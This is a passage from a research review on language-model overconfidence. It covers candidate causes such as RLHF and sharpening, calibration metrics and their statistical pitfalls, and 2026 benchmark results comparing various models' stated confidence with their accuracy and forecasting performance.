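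*AIA Forecaster* reports the racetrack pattern in language models, which often forecast about 60% when the true chance was more like 85%. The paper suggests RLHF as the likely reason but does not test this. It corrects the forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. On one set of questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

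In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), the same type of correction, called Platt scaling, instead made a GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score 1.68% worse, so hedging toward 50% is not a general trait of model forecasts. The results may differ because the AIA developers corrected the average of ten forecasts, while Yuan and colleagues corrected single ones. Averaging pulls forecasts toward the middle whenever they disagree, even if no individual forecast is too moderate.

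Shin's bookmaker and Ottaviani and Sørensen's last-minute bettors have no close counterparts in a language model. The model loses nothing when a user knows more than it does, and its answer doesn't come from a pool of bets placed on private information.

Snowberg and Wolfers's evidence for misperception at the racetrack comes from the prices of compound bets, so it doesn't make a wrong estimate any more likely in a language model. The mapping is useful for finding possible causes and choosing tests.

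### Earlier comparisons with human judgment under risk

Ethayarajh and colleagues have already applied prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice under risk, to language models. They showed that DPO and a common form of reinforcement learning implicitly treat people as more sensitive to losses than to gains. They left out the other half of the theory, which describes how people distort probabilities, because people don't see a language model's full probability distribution.

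In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) put the distortion of probabilities back into the model. In their example of a gamble, a person gives a 20% chance of the largest prize a weight of 30%, and a 60% chance of a moderate prize a weight of 50%. They proved that the limits on update size in common reinforcement learning algorithms are a special case of this distortion, and they built the distortion into new training methods. They had to assume that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes. They aimed to make training faster and more flexible, not to explain miscalibration.

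*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) addresses confidence more directly. It adjusts a model's calibrated probabilities with the inverse of the weighting function, so that the reader's distortion cancels the adjustment. On its curve, people treat 90% as about 79%, so the model would display a 79% chance as 90%. This suggests another way that rewards could become biased. Raters who discount high probabilities might reward overstatement because they misperceive the numbers, even if they don't prefer an assured tone.

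These three works use prospect theory, but not the favorite-longshot bias or the economists' method for choosing between its explanations.

### What each cause predicts

That method adds a kind of data for which the explanations make different predictions. At the racetrack, this data came from compound bets. For a language model, it can come from training checkpoints, reward-model scores, other confidence signals and new training runs. The table lists the results we would expect if each cause acted alone.

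| Cause | Change across training stages | Reward-model preferences | Behavior under RLVR | Agreement between confidence signals | Response to a changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong internal estimate | Can be present in the base model | No bias needed | Improves only if the estimate improves | All signals are too high, and probes find nothing better | Improves only as the model learns a better estimate |
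| Rewards for sounding sure | Appears in preference training, or in SFT if the examples sound assured | Assured wording scores higher with the answer held fixed | No increase, since there is no rater | Stated confidence is higher than the other signals | Stated confidence falls once assurance stops paying |
| Sharpening | Grows when training maximizes a reward or widens preference gaps | No bias needed | Increases without a rater | Token-probability and sampled confidence are too high; stated confidence may follow | Removing the bias toward assurance does little; penalizing confident errors helps |
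| Chat format | Appears once the model learns the format | No bias needed | Little change if the format stays the same | Confidence in the same answer depends on whose turn contains it | Little change unless the reward covers the model's judgments of its own answers |
| Measurement | Follows changes in prompts, questions or scoring | No bias needed | No real change | Signals disagree in ways that depend on the method | No real change; a corrected measurement removes the error |

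RLVR offers the clearest contrast between biased rewards and sharpening, but only if the model has not already had preference training, which could have taught it an assured style. The versions of Olmo 3 trained with RLVR directly from the base model mostly avoid this problem.

Agreement between signals is harder to interpret. If a model bases its stated confidence on a distribution that training has sharpened, all the signals will be too high, as they would be with a wrong estimate. Comparing training stages helps distinguish these two causes, since sharpening should grow during reward-based training. Signals can also disagree in an unexpected direction. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, which a preference for assured wording can't explain by itself.

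Discrimination adds information that the average gap leaves out. If rewards raised every stated figure by a similar amount, confidence would be too high but would still rank answers correctly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one frontier model showed this pattern on 87 open mathematical problems. It gave itself an average 62% chance of success and solved about 10%, but it tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved. The same pattern would appear if the model's underlying estimate were too high throughout. By contrast, adding a constant to a good estimate could not explain the results in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), where the stated confidence of five out of six models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

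The causes can also act together. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) suggests that a taste for risk may strengthen a betting bias that noisy probabilities have already produced. In a language model, preference training might train the model to sound confident while reinforcement learning narrows the underlying distribution. Evidence for one cause would then not rule out the other, and their effects need not be additive. If a narrowed distribution and a biased reward were each enough to make a model output "95%", removing only one would leave its stated confidence almost unchanged.

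## Measuring the error

Testing the causes in the table above requires a reliable measure of a model's overconfidence. To get one, a researcher chooses a confidence signal, a set of questions, a way to grade the answers and a score.

### Reading the confidence signal

On a multiple-choice test, the usual token-probability measure of confidence is the probability that the model's first token is the answer letter. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, the other three letters 0.02 between them, and the remaining 0.68 to words that could open a sentence, such as "The". Its raw confidence in B is 0.30, but its confidence as a share of the probability on the four letters is 0.94. Researchers report both under the same name. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both for five small models on five tests with five prompts each. The choice of definition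 changed the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the ECE was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one. Four tokens at 0.9 each, for example, give 0.66. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a common correction, which takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. Here that gives 0.9 again.

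The precision of sampled confidence depends on the number of samples. If a model would give some answer 60% of the time, an estimate of that share from twenty samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

A researcher can measure stated confidence by asking a model for a percentage along with its answer, or by asking afterwards how likely the answer is to be right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried both on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got 91% of them right, and the percentages it gave with its answers had an ECE of only 0.03. When asked afterwards about the same answers, it gave them a 78% chance of being right on average. For two models, rewording the later question without changing its meaning shifted the stated chance by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers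 across an 80% threshold.

The scale on which models report their confidence also matters. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that on the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Scores on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better. When the permitted range was 60 to 100, the models' scores stayed near the top.

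Models sometimes fail to state a usable confidence. With one wording of the prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee got a readable confidence from Mistral-7B for fewer than 5% of questions on three of the five tests. Leaving out such cases can bias the result if the missing answers differ from the rest. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also rejects models whose stated confidences cluster at the top of the scale, because it treats the measurement as having failed. That is sensible in a study of discrimination, but a user who sees "100%" on every answer is still misled.

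Most users never ask for a percentage, so researchers also need a way to turn hedged words into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had online workers rate how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 when GPT-5 rated the sentences directly. But the project kept only about 12,800 of 50,000 ratings, those close to the average for each level of confidence, so ordinary readers probably disagree much more than its test set implies. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) allows for disagreement by assigning each phrase a distribution of confidence instead of one number, although its ratings come from language models.

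### Choosing the questions

A model can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed studies in which people chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions. People were usually overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they got more.

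Juslin and colleagues attribute most of this effect to the studies' methods. With two options, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so any error in average confidence must be overconfidence when people get half the questions right and underconfidence when they get them all right. How researchers chose the questions also mattered, apart from how difficult the questions were. A benchmark built from questions that earlier models failed could therefore exaggerate the overconfidence users would see in practice.

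Differences in accuracy also distort comparisons between models. If two models both average 85% confidence, and one gets 60% right while the other gets 80% right, the first is overconfident by 25 points and the second by 5. That difference comes entirely from accuracy, since their average confidence is the same.

Chance produces a similar pattern even among identical models. Suppose several models all have 75% confidence and 75% true accuracy. On a given test, a model that happens to score 70% looks overconfident by 5 points, and one that scores 80% looks underconfident by 5. Plotting overconfidence against accuracy will show a perfect negative relationship, because the same lucky or unlucky score enters both figures. Measuring accuracy on half of the questions and the confidence gap on the other half removes this link.

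Multiple-choice tests usually force the model to answer, so they include guesses it might otherwise withhold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models first had to answer and were later allowed to abstain. They tended to abstain on questions where their forced answers had low confidence. Results with and without the option to abstain therefore cover different sets of answers.

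*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a 34.5% increase in abstention after adding an "Unknown" option. Replacing "Unknown" with random words preserved most of the effect, so some abstentions seem to come from the presence of an extra option rather than from doubt. Researchers must also decide how to score abstentions. Tao and colleagues leave them out of the ECE but count them as zero confidence when measuring discrimination, so frequent abstention can improve the discrimination score without affecting the ECE in the same way.

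### Grading the answers

Grading errors can make models look more overconfident than they are, and they are a particular risk on hard benchmarks because few people can check the answer key. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. They could confirm only 668 as originally written, repaired 1,143, and left 689 unresolved. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version.

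The change was even larger for the physics questions in the same exam. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts corrected the grading and removed flawed questions. If the model had stated 80% confidence on every question, its overconfidence would have fallen from 33 points to 1. However, the experts reviewed only questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed errors in its favor.

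Automatic graders can also be biased toward one style of answer. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) first graded responses with a program that compared them with a list of accepted answers. The program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. Under this grading, less accurate models had more informative confidence. With better grading, that relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. This kind of error is a particular risk when comparing training stages, because a post-trained model may use more words than its base model to give the same answer.

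### Computing the scores

The table shows ten invented answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. Six are right, and the average confidence is 81%, so the model is overconfident by 21 points overall.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +20 points |
| 85% | 2 | 2 | 100% | −15 points |
| 75% | 2 | 1 | 50% | +25 points |
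| 55% | 2 | 0 | 0% | +55 points |

To compute the ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. With ten bins of equal width, each row of the table has its own bin, and the ECE is $0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.27$. With five bins, the answers at 85% and 95% share a bin. The underconfidence at 85% cancels part of the overconfidence at 95%, so the ECE drops to 0.21 even though no answer has changed.

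The ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, because it uses the absolute value of each gap. A model that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same score. Average confidence minus accuracy, here +21 points, should therefore appear next to the ECE.

The Brier score avoids bins by taking the squared difference between each stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

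$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The total for the ten answers is 2.185, so the Brier score is 0.22, where lower is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model's stated confidence is $c$, the expected score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. The second term shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable, so a model that learns more can improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

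AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 pairs and ties in 4. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 19/24, or 0.79. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so adding 4 points to every confidence value would leave it unchanged.

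Suppose the model had instead stated 60% for all ten answers. Its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.24 and its AUROC would fall to 0.5. If a study reported only the ECE, this change would look like an improvement.

### Separating inflation from extremity

A regression can describe the shape of the error with two numbers. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. The regression predicts the log-odds that an answer is right from the log-odds of the stated confidence $c$:

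$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For a calibrated model, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means the model inflates every figure by the same amount in log-odds. A slope below 1 means its figures are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, which is the favorite-longshot pattern. The next table shows how often answers would be right in each case.

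| Stated confidence | Uniform inflation ($a=-1$, $b=1$) | Too extreme ($a=0$, $b=0.5$) | Betting pattern ($a=0$, $b=1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 55% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 87% | 81% | 99% |

Le ran this regression on Kalshi prices and found slopes from 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour to 1.83 for political contracts several days or weeks ahead. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applied an equivalent model to people's probability judgments and found that the main problem was answers too close to 0% or 100%.

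In both of those studies the probability is that an event happens, so a nonzero intercept means the probabilities lean toward "yes" or "no". When the probability is that the model's own answer is right, a negative intercept means overconfidence.

Estimating both the intercept and the slope requires answers at a wide range of confidence levels. For the model that states 95% and is right 70% of the time, an intercept of −2.10 with a slope of 1 fits exactly, and so does an intercept of 0 with a slope of 0.29. But at a stated 60%, the first pair predicts that 16% of answers are right and the second predicts 53%. Many models give few answers at such lower confidence levels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models put fewer than 5% of their responses below 50%, and that the models'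 wrong answers also clustered at high values. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to drop it or replace it with a value such as 99%, and this choice can change the slope.

The intercept and slope can hint at the cause. If raters had rewarded sounding sure equally at every level of confidence, the intercept would fall while the slope stayed near 1. If sharpening had doubled the log-odds of each answer in a two-option test, turning a well-calibrated 67% into 80% and a well-calibrated 81% into 95%, the slope would be 0.5.

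But neither pattern is enough to identify its cause. Raters might reward only the most emphatic claims, which would also lower the slope. A model with a wrong internal estimate could produce any combination of intercept and slope, and so can flawed grading. If a grader marks 10% of right answers wrong at every confidence level, measured accuracy can't exceed 90%, which flattens the curve at the top. Le treats the market slopes as descriptive for similar reasons, and estimates that roughly half of the variation between them is estimation noise.

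Researchers can also use the same regression to correct stated confidence, by replacing each stated figure with the predicted one. This is the Platt scaling that Yuan and colleagues applied to forecasts. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the slope was positive for all 22 model-task pairs. A positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so this method can correct the level of confidence but leaves AUROC unchanged.

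### Small samples and favorite numbers

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy over 100 answers has a standard error of 4 points ($\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$), so sampling error alone could easily produce scores between 72% and 88%. With ten answers in a bin, the standard error is almost 13 points.

Such chance errors add up in the ECE instead of canceling, because it counts every gap as positive. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence between 75% and 85%. Its ECE would average about 0.03 with all the answers in one bin, and about 0.10 with ten narrow bins of ten answers each. Using fewer bins reduces this error but lets more real gaps cancel, as they did in the example of the ten invented answers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes both problems. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability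 calibration metrics* (2025), even improved versions of the ECE need at least 500 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

When a model favors a few confidence values, most bins are nearly empty. If 900 of its 1,000 answers come at 90%, 95% or 100%, only 100 answers are left to measure calibration over the rest of the scale. Rounding also adds error. A model that estimates 92% but reports 95% because it favors that number overstates its estimate by 3 points. Dai and Wang suggest that such figures partly reflect a tendency to produce certain tokens.

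### How random error can look like bias

Studies of human judgment found overconfidence when they grouped judgments by stated probability, and underconfidence when they grouped them by the objective chance of the event. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. It showed that sound judgments plus random error can produce both.

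Suppose a model forecasts 900 events. A third of them have a 90% chance of happening, a third 50% and a third 10%. The model's internal estimates are exactly right, but its stated figures contain random error. The stated odds are nine times too low in a third of cases, correct in a third and nine times too high in a third. For an event with a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, the model therefore states 50% (1 to 1), 90% or 99% (81 to 1).

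| True chance | Stated when odds are too low | Stated when odds are correct | Stated when odds are too high | Average stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The model's forecast is 90% for 200 events. Half of these have a true chance of 90% and half 50%, so 70% of them happen, and the model looks overconfident by 20 points. If we group events by true chance instead, the 300 events with a 90% chance have an average forecast of 80%, and the model looks underconfident by 10 points. Over all 900 events, the average forecast and the share that happen are both 50%. A log-odds regression on these forecasts gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.44, which looks like sharpening even though the internal estimates are perfect.

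A researcher can check whether apparent overconfidence is systematic by asking for each forecast twice, grouping the forecasts by the first figure, and comparing the outcomes with the second. In the example, the 200 events that first received 90% would receive an average of 65% the second time, slightly below the 70% that happen, so the apparent overconfidence disappears. A systematic exaggeration would appear in both figures. Averaging the log-odds over many requests would recover the true chances of 90%, 50% and 10%.

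The errors in the two requests have to be independent. A model will normally repeat the same figure when the randomness in its output is turned off, so the second request should use different wording. Language models' ratings do vary between requests, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between two ratings of the same answers.

Random error can't explain every case of overconfidence. In the example, it pulls average forecasts toward 50%. The five small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested got between 16% and 29% right on a test with ten options per question, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than that. Random error could not have pushed the averages so far above 50%. Juslin and colleagues distinguish measurement error from a lasting mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Asking twice won't remove that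 mismatch, because it would recur each time.

Harvey (1997) objects that people who attribute overconfidence to random error are using the term "overconfidence" for something other than what psychologists set out to explain. The distinction changes little for someone who sees a single forecast of 90%, since such forecasts come true 70% of the time in either case. But a developer could remove random error by averaging the forecasts from several requests, while systematic exaggeration would need a different correction.

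## How current models err

Models released in 2026 err in different directions. On hard questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated far more confidence than their accuracy supported, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question in one benchmark. The studies below all measure stated confidence. The newest models they cover from these companies are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

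### Harder questions, larger gaps

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did best, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

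Lucky and unlucky scores can produce part of such a pattern, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which luck plays no role. Each model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which that person will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true chance for any guess. The models' stated confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true chance did. On average, they stated 34.2% for a one-year margin, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, when the true chance was 92.0%.

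The same effect appears in newer models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions, three times each, about an invented collection of financial documents. The models searched the documents with software tools and gave each answer a confidence from 0 to 100. They had only the documents needed for the answer in one condition and the whole collection in the other. Five of the models also took an easier quiz on reading charts. The table gives average stated confidence followed by the share of answers that were right, leaving out 14 answers to the document questions that had no stated confidence.

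| Model | Chart quiz | Needed documents only | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 98% / 97% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 98% / 84% | 100% / 85% | 94% / 73% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 94% / 95% | 96% / 83% | 95% / 74% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 90% / 96% | 92% / 87% | 85% / 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89% / 97% | 92% / 89% | 88% / 81% |
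| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | not tested | 91% / 89% | 89% / 81% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was about the same in all three tests, so the model was well calibrated on the quiz but overconfident by 19 points on the whole collection. Fable 5's average also hardly changed, and that model was underconfident by 8 points on the quiz and overconfident by 8 on the whole collection.

Grading errors probably inflate the gaps on the folder questions. Sánchez's grading program looked for the expected wording or a listed variant, so it failed some correct answers that wrote a date or a sum of money differently. Two of the 41 questions also had expected answers that conflicted with the source documents. Across the whole collection, the program marked 167 answers wrong, of which 120 (72%) had a stated confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading cut that share to about half. If the regrading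 only changed answers from wrong to right, at most 47 of the less confident answers were still marked wrong, and so at most about 47 of the confident ones were. The average gap across the six models would then fall from 14 points to about 5.

The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from the hardest task, settling open problems in geometric analysis. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted it would settle 62% of 87 such problems and settled 10%. The study had the model choose the problems itself and keep only those it gave at least a 50% chance. This selection would create a gap even if the model's estimates were noisy but right on average, because overestimates are more likely to pass the cutoff. A second, independent estimate for each problem would show how much of the gap comes from selection.

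### Differences between developers

On Sánchez's folder questions, the models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were overconfident by 13 to 21 points, and those from Anthropic, Alibaba and Zhipu by 2 to 11. The two groups differed mainly in how often they reported near-certainty. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90% or more for 241 of its 246 answers. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, and 82% of them were right. Fable 5 did so for 178 answers, which averaged 94% confidence and were right 92% of the time. These differences are less certain than they look because, on one faulty question, only three developers' models got credit, and their answers happened to include a detail that the question hadn't asked for.

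Anthropic's larger models also do well on a test with a different format. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four types, and ran the test three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.117. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Gemini got more answers right (83% against 76%), but Opus had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086).

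Both models narrowly beat a human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. The margin is smaller than the models' variation between runs, and the volunteer had the lowest ECE, at 0.053. On 200 answers, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance. The test therefore can't establish that the best models are better calibrated than this volunteer or people in general.

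Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question: spatial puzzles, multi-step arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models often gave 25% confidence, the accuracy expected from random guessing, but were right more often than that. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than that figure implies.

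Models from one developer can differ more than the best models from different developers. Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, twice as bad as guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right. It got 55% of its answers right and had an ECE of 0.344. Most of its overconfidence was on the spatial and word-recall questions, but even this model was slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones.

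Newer versions often did better, but not always. Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and then 0.103 (4.6), while Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. Opus improved partly because its accuracy rose from 67% to 76%, but its ECE also fell, from 0.124 to 0.069.

### Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tests how well each model's confidence discriminates between its correct and incorrect answers. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand, and the youngest had written the most formal answer. Six models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence, in sessions repeated with different framings and orders. In the table, the first two columns cover the version without background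 information. The correlation between confidence and correctness covers four versions.

| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Guessing would get a third of the matches right. Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points, and DeepSeek V4 was overconfident by 65. Only Fable 5 was noticeably more confident when right than when wrong. According to the study, stated confidence is a better indicator of which model is answering than of whether the answer is correct.

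That conclusion may not extend beyond these three texts. Repeating the sessions shows how consistently a model reads the same texts, not how well it would read others, so one misreading can count as dozens of confident errors. Confidence also stayed within a narrow range for most of the models, which left little variation to correlate with correctness. A model's confidence can also change with the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% here and 98% or more on Sánchez's questions.

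In other tests, the models' confidence was a useful signal. When Qwen3.8-Max searched the whole collection, all ten of its answers below 60% confidence were wrong, and 93% of its answers at 90% or above were right. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 (24%) of the 17 open problems it had rated at 75% or higher, but only 5 (7%) of the other 70.

The results on the open problems also suggest that the model inflated all its estimates rather than making them too extreme, though the evidence is weak because there were only nine successes in total. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems it rated in the fifties and 3 of the 8 it rated in the eighties. On the log-odds scale, its estimates were too high by about 3.1 in the lower group and 2.1 in the upper one. If they had been too extreme, the error would have been larger in the upper group.

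### Reasoning effort

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On the life-expectancy test, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' confidence also tracked difficulty better. The researchers measured how much a model's overconfidence rose as the questions became harder, where a value near 1 means that its confidence barely changed with difficulty and a value near 0 means that it followed difficulty closely. The average was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996.

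Several of the chat models were older or smaller, which could explain part of the difference. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. The reasoning model R1 had an ECE of 0.031 and V3 had 0.124, although their guesses were about equally good. But their post-training also differed, so this result can't separate the effect of reasoning before answering from the effect of the training that taught R1 to do it.

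ffrench-Constant and colleagues varied the effort of a single model. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Its ECE stayed between 0.067 and 0.078. These differences are hardly larger than the variation between runs, so extra effort seems to have done little for calibration on these questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports the opposite effect, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. Its main evidence is GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. That figure seems to result from a scoring error. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once, so it was apparently reporting confidence in its own answer. The scoring would then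 have treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". If the figures are read as confidence in its own answers, GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80%, 15 points above its accuracy of 65%. This is still clear overconfidence, but it doesn't show that reasoning was the cause.

### Forecasts of real events

Language models' forecasts can be too moderate or too extreme, depending on whether they are single forecasts or averages and on what information the model has, whereas betting prices usually err by being too moderate.

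Of the five models in the Kalshi study, only Claude Opus 4.5 gave probabilities that mostly agreed with its yes-or-no answers. Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Events to which it gave less than 10% (5% on average) happened 19% of the time, and events to which it gave more than 90% (95% on average) happened 70% of the time. A log-odds line through these two groups has a slope of about 0.4, compared with a slope above 1 for the betting pattern, but the estimate is imprecise because the groups contain only 36 and 20 events. On Polymarket, by contrast, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar, so the market slightly underpriced strong favorites.

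Random error can also make single forecasts too extreme. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. Shrinking its forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.9%, while averaging ten separate forecasts of each event improved it by 6.6%. Variation between attempts therefore reduced this system's accuracy more than any general tendency that simple shrinkage could correct.

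Averaged forecasts can be too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system, which combines several forecasts, would have scored best with its log-odds multiplied by 2.27, which moves forecasts away from 50%. In the same comparison, the best multiplier for human "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, was 1.72. Overly moderate forecasts are therefore not unique to language models or their training.

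Models come close to calibration when they can see market prices. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected forecasts of 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports, and gave every model the same news and current market prices. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had ECEs of 0.041 to 0.043, compared with 0.069 for the prices. GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 was about the same as the market's 0.187. Because the models could start from the market's estimate, these results can't show how well calibrated they would be without it.

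In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions, without search or market prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who used the average frequency of "yes" as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216.

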